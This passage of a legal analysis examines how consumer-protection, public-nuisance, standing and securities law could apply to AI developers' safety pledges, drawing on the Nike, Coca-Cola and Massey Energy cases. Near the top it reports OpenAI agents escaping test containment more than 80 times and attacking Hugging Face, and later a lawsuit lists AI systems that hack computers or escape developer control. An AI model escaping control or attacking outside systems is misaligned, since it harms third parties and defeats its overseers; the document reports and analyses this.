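California is trying to cover that gap. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The state sued under the UCL and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the whole public. (California and Delaware had already obtained safety terms in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but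 under charity and corporate law.)

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments that could contain them. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks, and by its own account learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. OpenAI has since admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

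These statements are much better to challenge than "core to our mission", because a court can compare them with monitoring records. California argues that the statements misled the public as well as OpenAI's customers, and the state does not have to find a customer who lost money. A state can therefore sue over what a company says about how it tests its models, even if the danger falls mostly on people who aren't its customers.

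The deception claim still doesn't fit the injury well. Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI had described its testing honestly, since no warning would have kept the agents out. The possible penalties again depend on how a judge counts violations. The UCL allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would bring at most $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, while counting every Californian who used its products could bring billions.

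The nuisance claim avoids the first problem because it does not depend on anyone reading or believing a statement. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the remedy was a fund to remove the hazard. Other states are less receptive. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids, partly because it did not want judges to take over the regulation of lawful products.

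If California wins its nuisance claim, it could obtain an order governing how OpenAI contains its agents, which would protect people who have never used ChatGPT. But the order would be based on the danger of the testing, and OpenAI's assurances would serve mainly as evidence of what it knew. For a risk that has not yet produced an incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, an attorney general could still seek penalties for a false claim about testing, but would find it about as hard as the FTC does to prove that the claim was material.

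## Nike and Coca-Cola: consumer suits over statements of corporate conduct

California's claim that OpenAI misdescribed how it tests its models concerns the company's conduct more than its product. Most safety pledges are also about conduct, and a customer's chatbot may work the same way whether the pledges are true or false. In two earlier cases, one about the factories that made Nike's shoes and the other about Coca-Cola's plastic bottles, the companies argued that consumer law could not apply to their statements about their conduct. Both lost that argument on appeal, but no court has decided whether either company misled anyone.

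### Nike's replies to its critics

From October 1996, news reports accused the Asian factories that made Nike's shoes of paying workers less than the legal minimum wage, forcing them to work overtime and exposing them to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It said that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and worked in conditions that met local safety rules. Nike also funded a report by former US ambassador Andrew Young, which found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions, and promoted it in full-page newspaper advertisements.

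Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike on behalf of the public in 1998 under the UCL and California's false advertising law. He wanted Nike to give up the money it had made through false statements and to run a court-approved campaign correcting them.

Two lower courts ruled for Nike on First Amendment grounds. The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech. Commercial speech is, at its core, an offer to sell something, and a state may ban it outright if it is false or misleading, even if the company made an honest mistake. Factual errors in debate about a public issue get more protection. Kasky's case therefore depended on whether Nike's letters and press releases were commercial speech.

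In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Nike's statements about its labor practices were commercial speech. Under the court's test, the speaker must be in business, and the intended audience must be buyers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters. The content must be factual claims about the company's own products or operations, made to promote sales. The statement does not have to look like an advertisement.

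Nike plainly met the first condition. University athletic departments were large buyers of its shoes. The press releases were addressed to the general public, but Kasky cited a letter to a newspaper in which Nike's director of communications encouraged shoppers to remember the company's leadership on factory conditions "during the shopping season". Wages and working hours were facts about its own operations that Nike could check. Nike's opinions on globalisation, or on what standards American companies should observe abroad, remained fully protected even in the same letter as factual claims.

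Justice Ming Chin, dissenting, objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual error. Justice Janice Rogers Brown argued that the court could not separate Nike's facts from its opinions, because its labour practices were the public issue. The majority answered that nothing forced Nike to combine the two. Brown was more realistic about such debates, since a company accused of mistreating workers can hardly reply with general remarks about trade.

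The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, heard arguments in April 2003 and dismissed the case in June in a one-sentence order, *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Kasky* (2003). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Nike's statements were "a blending of commercial speech and debate on issues of public importance", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nike v. Kasky*. Nike settled that September, agreeing to spend $1.5 million on workplace programmes through the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. It admitted no liability, and no court had ruled on whether its statements were true, according to the joint announcement published by Nike (2003).

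The dismissal left the constitutional question open for the rest of the country, but the California ruling still binds that state's courts. The ruling should help California in its case against OpenAI, because a claim that staff constantly oversee experimental models is a factual claim about the company's operations.

### Coca-Cola's goals

Earth Island Institute, an environmental nonprofit, sued Coca-Cola in the District of Columbia in 2021. It alleged that the company presented itself as working towards sustainability while generating 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year, more than any other company in the world. Coca-Cola had set some measurable goals, including making all its packaging recyclable by 2025. By 2030, it planned to use at least 50% recycled material in its packaging and to help collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one it sold. Other statements were vaguer,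 such as "Scaling sustainability solutions and partnering with others is a focus of ours."

The trial court dismissed the case in 2022, calling the statements aspirational, with "no promises or measurable datapoints" that could make them true or false. It added that they described the company's ethos, not its goods, and that Earth Island could not combine many separate statements into one misrepresentation. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit* quotes the judge as writing that courts could not be expected to decide whether a company was really committed to a "world without waste". This is a reasonable worry about the slogans, but the recycling goals had percentages and dates.

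In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal, reasoning that a company that announces a goal can lead reasonable consumers to believe it is taking, or at least intends to take, steps that could achieve it. The court compared Coca-Cola to a husband who tells his wife he will do what it takes to lose weight but never intends to change his diet or exercise. In the court's view, he misleads her when he says it, and he is lying if he tells her six months later that he is doing what it takes. The court applied the usual rule about insincere promises to language that stops short of a promise. Such language is also common in safety pledges.

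Coca-Cola also argued that a statement is puffery if nobody can determine precisely whether it is true. The court disagreed and said a jury should usually decide what reasonable consumers would make of a vague claim. It suspected that companies would not work so hard on a green image if vague assurances had no effect on buyers. In investor suits, judges often dismiss cases over vague statements long before a jury would hear them.

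The appeals court also rejected the trial court's other two reasons. The District's consumer law defines goods and services to include every stage of the economic process, so it covers how Coca-Cola makes its packaging and what happens to it afterwards. Earth Island could rely on several statements in combination if consumers were likely to see them together and Earth Island did not take them out of context.

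The appeals court had to assume that Earth Island's allegations were true, and it was interpreting an unusually broad statute. The case then went back to the trial court, which does not appear to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026. In December 2024 Coca-Cola replaced some of its goals with weaker ones, including 35–40% recycled material by 2035. The change does not prove that the old goals were insincere, but Earth Island would have a much stronger case if internal documents showed that managers had given up on those goals years earlier.

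Companies have defeated similar suits elsewhere. Earth Island also sued Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and other companies in California, where the court dismissed its Unfair Competition Law claim because it had not pleaded reliance or enough facts, according to Patterson Belknap, Coca-Cola's law firm. The companies won the rest of the case in March 2026, according to PepsiCo's lawyers at Weil. A New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of New York City's suit over how BP, Exxon and Shell described their environmental effects, according to Law360's *Energy Companies' Win In NYC Greenwashing Suit Affirmed*. The FTC has also criticised the District's own deception suit against oil companies as a "grab bag" of theories, according to Fisher (2026), *FTC attacks D.C.'s 'grab bag' climate change lawsuit*.

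### Why buyers might care

Mistreating factory workers does not change how well a shoe fits, so a statement about their treatment is material only if it affects buyers' choices for some other reason, usually that they do not want their money to support something they think is wrong. The California Supreme Court said that labour practices matter to "a significant segment of the buying public", though it cited no figures. It also pointed to older laws against false claims about who made a product or where, such as false "Made in U.S.A." labels and false claims that blind workers made the goods.

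Earth Island cited a survey in which 47% of consumers said they wanted to do business with environmentally conscious retailers. This was enough to let the case proceed, but it would be fairly weak evidence at trial, because people often tell pollsters they care about things they ignore when shopping.

An experiment would be more convincing. An enforcer could show two groups of potential customers the same page about a chatbot, include the developer's safety pledge in only one version, and compare how many in each group choose to subscribe. The developer's marketing department may already have run a test like this. If so, the enforcer could ask for the results.

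The shoe buyers' reasoning could extend to AI. Someone who pays a developer $20 a month is helping to fund its next model, and might cancel on learning that the company skips the tests for dangerous capabilities it pledged to run. The pledge can be material even if the model poses no special danger to that customer. But perhaps few customers have heard of the pledge.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

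The main free-speech objection to these suits is that companies will stop talking about their conduct if every factual error can lead to a lawsuit. Nike did stop publishing corporate responsibility reports in October 2002, and after the settlement it withheld its 2002 report and limited its public appearances in California. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press said it had joined 39 other media organisations in a brief warning that the California ruling would discourage businesses from speaking to reporters (*Nike settles controversial First Amendment case*, 2003).

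The California majority expected little harm of this kind, because a company that speaks to sell its products has a strong reason to continue and can check facts about its own business more easily than anyone else. If the threat of liability makes the company check more carefully, buyers get better information.

Nike's later behaviour gives this reply some support. In April 2005 it published a 108-page report that acknowledged continuing problems with working hours, wages and harassment. It also became the first company in its industry to voluntarily name the factories that made its products, more than 700 of them, according to Nike (2005). But by then the lawsuit was over and California voters had limited who could bring another. Nike might have stayed quiet much longer under the old rules.

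The majority's argument is also weaker for safety frameworks than for ordinary advertising. Nike would struggle to sell shoes without advertising them, but it can sell them without a responsibility report, and a developer could sell a model without voluntary safety pledges. Worried lawyers will probably remove the most specific commitments first, because those are the easiest to prove false. "We test every model for help with biological weapons" might become "we take biological risks seriously". The Coca-Cola ruling makes this tactic less reliable, since a vague statement can also lead to a trial, but a company that fears both kinds of statement may publish neither.

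This objection is strongest when a company makes an honest mistake. It is much weaker when the company's own records contradict its public statements, and enforcers could avoid most of the damage by bringing only such cases. A developer that accurately publishes an embarrassing test result also faces little risk under deception law, although the result might help someone sue it on other grounds.

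In its suit against Coca-Cola, Earth Island asked only for a declaration that the company broke the law, an order to stop, and its legal costs. Coca-Cola could probably comply by deleting or qualifying the statements, without using any less plastic. An AI developer that lost a similar case might likewise withdraw its pledge, which would make its advertising more honest without making its models safer.

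### An AI developer's essay

Anthropic published its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, the month it made its Claude model more widely available to businesses. Much of the essay is argument, including the claims that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution and that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. Under the Nike ruling, these opinions have full protection, even if publishing them also helps Anthropic attract customers.

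The essay also contains claims about Anthropic's own conduct. The company said it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. If one of these claims had been false, a plaintiff would have little trouble meeting the speaker and content parts of the Nike test, because Anthropic is a business and the claims describe its own operations, which it could easily check.

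It would be harder to show that the essay was addressed to customers. Nike wrote directly to people who bought its shoes, while Anthropic's essay reads as a contribution to a debate about AI and offers nothing for sale. An enforcer would want evidence that Anthropic meant it to reach customers, such as emails in which sales staff sent it to a bank that was comparing AI suppliers. Even then, a judge outside California might follow Brown and treat Anthropic's conduct as part of the public issue, since a developer can hardly explain how companies should handle dangerous models without saying how it handles its own.

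The reasons for giving commercial speech less protection also apply poorly to some safety statements. Nike could find out what its factories paid, and Anthropic can find out which research it has published, but no developer can check in the same way whether a model it has not yet built will be safe. Such a prediction is closer to scientific opinion, and a court should be more reluctant to punish it if it proves wrong.

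The Coca-Cola ruling would be more useful for challenging Anthropic's stated motive for withholding research, which was to avoid speeding up AI progress. That explanation would have been false if executives had really withheld research only to keep it from competitors. A critic might also argue, as Earth Island did about recycling, that withholding papers achieves little while the company keeps building advanced models. But Anthropic explained in the same essay why it thought safety research required such models, so a reasonable reader would have known about the tension.

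Earth Island could also cite a number, alleging that only 8.7% of recyclable plastic in the United States is recycled. There is no comparable figure for how much a developer's safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A jury could find that a developer announced a safety programme and never hired anyone to run it. But if the developer employed 200 safety researchers and its critics thought the work was hopeless, the jury would have to settle a scientific dispute that researchers have not settled.

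## Four advocacy groups against five AI developers: who has standing to sue

Marc Kasky could sue Nike in 1998 without claiming that its statements had caused him any loss. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a private party must now show standing, the right to bring a suit, by proving that it lost money or property because of what the company did. This requirement is hard to meet in a suit over a safety pledge, because a developer that promises to protect humanity is not selling that protection to anyone in particular.

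In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five AI developers under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They avoided part of the standing problem by suing over the danger of the companies' work rather than the companies' promises about it.

### The complaint

On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an injunction that would stop each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than its best on the day of the complaint. It would also stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

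The groups use the unlawful and unfair branches of the UCL, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. The unlawful branch lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law. Here the groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They object to five practices, listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

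- AI systems that improve themselves
- the development of AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

The fraudulent branch, which covers statements likely to deceive the public, would be the obvious choice for a case about a broken safety pledge, but the groups use the companies' statements mainly as evidence of danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". It also cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."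 In a deception case, the groups would have to argue instead that the companies had said something untrue.

The groups must therefore prove that developing more capable AI is itself illegal or unfair, but they do not have to find a false statement or anyone who believed one. Escaped agents that broke into other organisations' systems are good evidence for part of this claim, since hacking is already a crime. It is much harder to show that a company breaks the law by building a better model that has not yet hurt anyone.

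Hetzscholdt thinks the groups have substantial evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for this injunction. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines although nobody can predict their behaviour with certainty. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because regulators must approve a new aircraft or medicine before a company can sell it, and no American regulator has to approve a new AI model. But it shows why a judge might prefer ordering specific safeguards to ordering a freeze. The judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at some tasks and worse at others. California judges can decline to use the UCL to settle complex questions of economic policy, and the companies will probably ask for that here.

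After Florida asked a court in September to halt OpenAI's development of new models, OpenAI, one of the defendants, said it had paused training its most capable ones until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The pause is a safety pledge that OpenAI can presumably end whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, whereas under an injunction it would need the court's permission to resume.

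Meta declined to comment on the groups' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no company had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Lost money and reliance

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers exploited this by suing large numbers of small businesses, such as car repair shops, over minor violations and then offering to settle. In November 2004 California voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property as a result of" the practice. This requirement does not apply to suits by the state, including California's case against OpenAI.

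Smokers who said cigarette companies had spent decades lying about the dangers of smoking brought In re Tobacco II Cases (2009). The California Supreme Court held that under Proposition 64, someone who sues over a false statement must actually have relied on it. But the statement need only have been a substantial factor in the purchase, not the only or main reason for it. A judge can infer reliance if the statement was material, and someone who saw a long advertising campaign does not have to identify particular advertisements. In a class action, only the named plaintiffs must show reliance to have standing.

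The same court explained what counts as lost money in Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011). Kwikset had labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although some contained screws or pins made in Taiwan. The company argued that its customers had lost nothing because they received working locks. The court ruled that a customer who would not have bought the lock without the false label had lost money, even if the lock worked. It compared these customers to people who pay for kosher food or conflict-free diamonds and receive something else.

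Kwikset is useful in a case about a safety pledge because a chatbot's users can argue that they wanted to buy from a careful company and did not get what they paid for, even if the chatbot works well. Only users who paid something can make this argument.

### Suing over diverted resources

The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms that each company's models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They do not claim to have lost money as customers.

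This argument comes from California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors from its network if they referred too many patients to doctors outside it. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising members and responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that those hours could count as lost money or property, because the association could have used them for something else.

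The court set limits to stop advocacy groups from creating standing whenever they dislike a company. The group must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and the company's practice must threaten that mission. The group must also have spent the resources responding to the threat, not suing or preparing to sue.

Irreplaceable Education Fund seems to have been careful about this, since it says it moved resources to AI risks from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more difficulty establishing standing, because its purpose is to work on AI risk and the companies can argue that it would have spent the money anyway. That difficulty may not matter much, since a case can generally go ahead if one plaintiff has standing.

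The groups also have to connect their spending to each defendant. The incidents they name at the start of the complaint involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a group spent 300 hours dealing with escaped agents, Meta could argue that none of those hours were a response to anything Meta did. The groups would probably reply that all five companies are racing to build the same kind of system, but a judge may want to see what each group did in response to each company.

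It is less clear whether diverting resources would give a group standing to sue over a false safety pledge. The Aetna case concerned an insurer's policy, not a false statement, so the association did not have to show that it had believed anything. Under Tobacco II, a group that sued under the fraudulent branch would probably have to show its own reliance. An organisation that campaigns against AI companies would have trouble convincing a judge that it trusted their promises. Buying a subscription after learning that a pledge was false would not help, because the group would not have been deceived. The difficulty of showing reliance is reason enough for the groups to have chosen the unlawful and unfair branches.

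### The District of Columbia and the federal courts

Advocacy groups can sue much more easily under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. A public interest organisation can sue on behalf of consumers if it has a sufficient connection to their interests. In Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods (2021), the District's highest court let an animal welfare group challenge advertisements for "natural" meat without showing any injury of its own. This helps explain why Earth Island's suit against Coca-Cola survived in the District while the group's UCL claim failed in California.

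An advocacy group would therefore do better to sue over a false safety pledge in the District than in California. The group would still have to prove the pledge was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and the court might limit its order to statements that reach people in the District. But a developer could hardly publish one safety framework for the District and another for everyone else, so even a narrow order could change what the developer tells the whole country. The District's law would be much less useful for stopping the development of new models, which is what the four groups want.

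Federal courts are stricter than California's about who can sue. The US Constitution limits them to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The US Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages over the false matches, because the company had not sent their reports to anyone during the period at issue. A lawsuit over a false safety pledge would probably fail for the same reason if the pledge caused the plaintiff no loss.

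The US Supreme Court has also made it harder for groups to sue over diverted resources. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), medical groups that opposed an abortion drug said the agency's decisions had led them to spend money on studies and public campaigns. The court unanimously ruled that a group cannot gain standing merely by spending money to gather information and argue against the defendant's actions. If the four groups spent mostly on research and campaigning, they would probably lose in federal court.

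State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, but the 2024 decision could still hurt the groups in California. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and the California Supreme Court drew on older federal cases in Aetna. The AI companies may argue that the 2024 decision weakened the federal law Aetna relied on. A San Francisco trial judge must follow Aetna unless the California Supreme Court changes it, so this argument would matter mainly on appeal.

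Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were already sceptical in September about suits to prevent an AI catastrophe. Standing is one reason for scepticism, because courts mostly hear cases about losses that have happened or are about to happen.

### Five possible plaintiffs

Suppose a developer pledges in its safety framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases a model without testing it and hides that it skipped the test. Five parties in California find out and want to sue.

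| Plaintiff | Loss | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Paying subscriber | Some or all of the subscription price | Yes, if the pledge was a substantial reason for paying |
| Free user | Usually none | Possible, but does not make up for the missing loss |
| Business customer | Contract price and the cost of switching | Often documented |
| Rival developer | Lost sales | None of its own; its customers may have relied |
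| Member of the public | None before the model causes harm | None |

The subscriber has the simplest case under Kwikset, but must have known about the pledge before paying. Someone who first reads the framework after a scandal did not rely on it. A subscriber who pays monthly has a slightly better chance, because each renewal is a new decision to pay. Reading a news article about the pledge in March and renewing in April because of it would be enough.

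A court would be less likely to let that subscriber represent millions of others. Judges often refuse to approve a class action when many proposed members never saw the false statement. The tobacco companies had advertised so heavily that almost every smoker had seen their claims, but few chatbot users have read a safety framework. The developer's terms of service may also require private arbitration and ban class actions. In McGill v. Citibank (2017), however, the California Supreme Court refused to enforce terms that waived a customer's right to seek, in any forum, an injunction protecting the public.

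Each subscriber could recover only a small amount, because the UCL allows repayment but not damages, and the subscriber did receive a working chatbot. In a hypothetical case where the pledge accounted for 5% of the value of a $20 monthly subscription, each subscriber would have overpaid by $12 a year, and a million subscribers could together recover $12 million. An expert would have to estimate the actual percentage, perhaps by asking people to choose between chatbots with different prices and safety policies.

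Subscribers also disagree about what they want from safety pledges. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" by slowing development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They call the agreement an illegal restraint on competition, and ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged slowdown may have harmed paying subscribers. A developer that broke a pledge to slow down could say it gave such customers what they wanted. This would not defeat the standing of a subscriber who had paid because of the pledge, since Kwikset protects that person's own preferences, but it could help the developer argue that the pledge was not material to reasonable consumers.

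Free users may have relied on the pledge as much as anyone, but they paid nothing. They could argue that giving up their personal data was an economic loss. In Calhoun v. Google (2021), a federal judge in California accepted that losing control of personal information can be such a loss, though other judges have disagreed. The argument works best when a company breaks a promise about the data itself. A user whose conversations stayed private would have trouble showing that they lost anything because a model was untested.

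The business customer probably has the best evidence. A hospital that buys access to a model may have asked about testing before it signed, and its emails would show that the answer mattered. It can also point to the cost of replacing the model in its software. But it may not be able to use the UCL, because a California appeals court held in Linear Technology v. Applied Materials (2007) that a company cannot rely on that law when its claim is based on contracts that do not involve the general public or individual consumers. The hospital could instead seek damages for fraud or breach of contract. A buyer can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the testing promise in the contract, where it could enforce the promise without proving deception.

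The rival's loss could be large. If it delayed its own model by six weeks to finish its tests, it may have lost customers to the developer that skipped them. Judges disagree about whether the UCL lets a business sue over a false statement that only its customers believed. Even if it does, the business cannot recover lost profits. The rival would do better under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue for damages over false advertising. That law covers false claims about a company's "commercial activities" as well as its products, and the rival itself need not have believed the claim. The rival would have to prove that the pledge was part of the developer's advertising or promotion and that the falsehood reduced the rival's sales or damaged its reputation.

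A large AI company could easily afford such a lawsuit, and its engineers would know what to look for in the developer's records. But the company has probably made similar pledges, so the developer could countersue and demand the company's test results. A smaller company that markets itself mainly on safety might be more willing to take that risk.

The member of the public has the most to lose if the model helps someone make a weapon, but cannot sue under the UCL merely for being in greater danger. Spending money on precautions would probably not give them standing. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from people who had paid to avoid government surveillance that they feared but could not show was imminent.

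Someone already harmed by a model may be able to sue over the harm itself instead of the broken promise. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can claim the cost of repairing them, and it does not have to show that it relied on the developer's pledge if it sues over the hacking. The broken pledge may still help it prove that the developer knew the risk. Victims of a biological attack would probably sue the developer for negligence and use its promise to test as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

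## Massey Energy, BP and Cruise: safety statements made to investors

If a company lies about safety, its investors have a clearer loss than most members of the public, because the share price usually falls when the truth comes out. They do not need to have bought the product or been in danger from it. But under Rule 10b-5, the federal securities fraud rule, they must prove much more than the FTC must in a deception case.

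Shareholders of Massey Energy, BP and General Motors, Cruise's parent company, sued under the rule after serious accidents. Judges allowed some claims and dismissed others, sometimes reaching different results on nearly identical statements. None of the three cases has reached a verdict, so the rulings indicate which statements investors can sue over but do not establish that anyone lied.

### What investors must prove

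The federal appeals judge Patrick Higginbotham (2015), in *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.*, listed six elements of a private claim under Rule 10b-5:

1. A material misrepresentation or omission. The statement must be false, or misleading because of what it leaves out, and a reasonable investor must be likely to consider the fact important.
2. Scienter. The speaker must have intended to deceive investors or been severely reckless about the truth.
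3. A connection with buying or selling a security. People who merely kept shares they already owned cannot sue.
4. Reliance. The investor must have traded because of the statement, although courts often presume this for shares on a large exchange.
5. Economic loss. The investor must have lost money, typically by paying more for the shares than they were worth.
6. Loss causation. The misstatement must have caused the loss, which a general fall in the market or unrelated bad news might otherwise explain.

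When the SEC sues, it has to prove only the first three.

Class actions depend on the presumption of reliance. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the US Supreme Court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects all public information, true or false, so anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on any false statement. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price, as Goldman Sachs tried to do over its statements about ethics. People who invest in a company before its shares trade publicly cannot use the presumption, so an early backer of an AI developer would have to show that they knew about a safety pledge and invested partly because of it.

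Scienter is often the hardest element to prove. The speaker must have known that the statement could mislead investors, or the danger must have been so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it, so carelessness is not enough. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors must describe specific facts that make a guilty explanation at least as convincing as any innocent one, normally before they can demand the company's internal documents.

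Investors' claims also depend on who knew the statement was false. Federal courts in Texas, where BP's investors sued, look at the state of mind of the person who made or approved the statement, not the combined knowledge of all employees, as the trial judge Keith Ellison (2013) explained in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*. If an AI developer's chief executive tells investors that every model passed its safety tests, and only a junior engineer knows that one did not, the FTC could call the statement deceptive, but investors would probably lose if they sued.

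### Puffery

Judges dismiss many investor suits, usually before hearing any evidence, because they consider the statements puffery. Their tests for puffery overlap. Some judges ask whether anything measurable could prove the statement false. In a case about the tyre maker Bridgestone, a federal appeals court rejected certain statements as "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable". Other judges ask whether the statement could have affected the share price, and generally assume that vague optimism does not. Suits over a company's predictions usually fail too, unless the company worded them as guarantees, according to a summary of the BP rulings on Mondaq, a legal news site.

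The doctrine assumes that investors learn nothing from a statement every company makes. All mining companies say they care about safety, so hearing it from one gives investors no reason to pay more for its shares. Early dismissal also spares companies years of litigation over a slogan.

The main criticism of dismissing cases for puffery is that judges are guessing. Whether a statement matters to investors is a question of fact, but the judge usually answers it just by reading the statement. The law professor Stefan Padfield made this objection in his 2008 article *Is Puffery Material to Investors? Maybe We Should Ask Them*. A judge may be right that fund managers ignore slogans but wrong about people investing their own savings. Companies also seem to think such statements work, as the D.C. Court of Appeals suspected when it ruled against Coca-Cola.

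The doctrine makes most sense for unprompted slogans. It is harder to justify when a company has just had a fatal accident, as Massey and BP had, and investors want to know whether another is likely. "Safety comes first" then answers a question that affects the value of the shares.

### Massey Energy's injury rate and slogans

Massey was the largest coal producer in Appalachia. In 2006 a fire at one of its West Virginia mines killed two miners, and the company agreed to give its board more responsibility for overseeing safety. Massey then told investors that it put safety ahead of production. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, said at an investor conference that the company's safety programmes "far exceed the law". On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. The share price fell from $54.69 to $45.22 in two days.

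Judge Irene Berger of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia let the investors sue over all three kinds of statement they challenged (*In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, 2012). Massey's injury rate was the easiest to test. It counts injuries that keep a worker from normal work for at least a day, per 200,000 hours worked. Massey reported 1.67 for 2009 and called it a company record. Five months after the explosion, it corrected the figure to 2.33, 40% higher, and raised the rates for 2007 and 2008 by almost 30%. Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures, but miners had told Congress that the company discouraged injured workers from filing the paperwork and paid some of them to sit in the bathhouse instead. Blankenship's pay also depended partly on the rate.

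The investors also challenged slogans, including "job one every day" and "recognized industry leader in safety". Massey called them puffery, but Berger disagreed because they described past achievements and current goals, so a court could determine whether they were true. She also said Massey had made them material by telling investors that a safe mine was a profitable one. Federal data supported the investors. In 2009, inspectors took 7.03 serious enforcement actions per 1,000 inspection hours at Massey's large underground mines, compared with a national average of 2.95.

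Those figures are good evidence that Massey was not an "industry leader" but weaker evidence that safety was not "job one", because a company can care about safety and still be bad at it. Berger treated the two phrases alike. Other judges have been stricter with investors. In 2022 a New York judge let investors sue the coal company Peabody over what it had said about a mine fire but dismissed their other claims, including those about its safety practices, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*.

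Massey had also written, as a risk factor in its annual filings, that safety violations "occur from time to time". The Upper Big Branch mine alone received more than 500 citations in 2009. Berger held that the statement could mislead investors because it presented a constant problem as an occasional one.

Massey's best defence was that investors could have looked up every violation on a government website. Companies can sometimes win by showing that the market already knew the truth, but the information must have reached the public with enough force to counterbalance the misleading statement. Berger left for later whether the website's information had done so, but noted that investors could not have learned there about Massey's system for warning miners that inspectors had arrived. An AI developer might try the same defence if it published worrying test results in a long technical report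 while reassuring investors elsewhere. Its chances would be better than Massey's if analysts had read and discussed the report.

To show scienter, the investors relied partly on the reforms that followed the 2006 fire. Under those reforms, a committee of Massey's board was supposed to receive reports on accidents and their causes, so its members were in a position to know that the public statements were misleading. A board safety committee at an AI company could create similar evidence. This gives directors a reason to avoid written reports, but also a reason to check the company's statements to investors against the reports they receive.

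Massey mine managers had kept two sets of inspection books, an accurate one for themselves and a cleaned-up version for inspectors, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, settled the investors' suit for $265 million, and the court approved the settlement in 2014.

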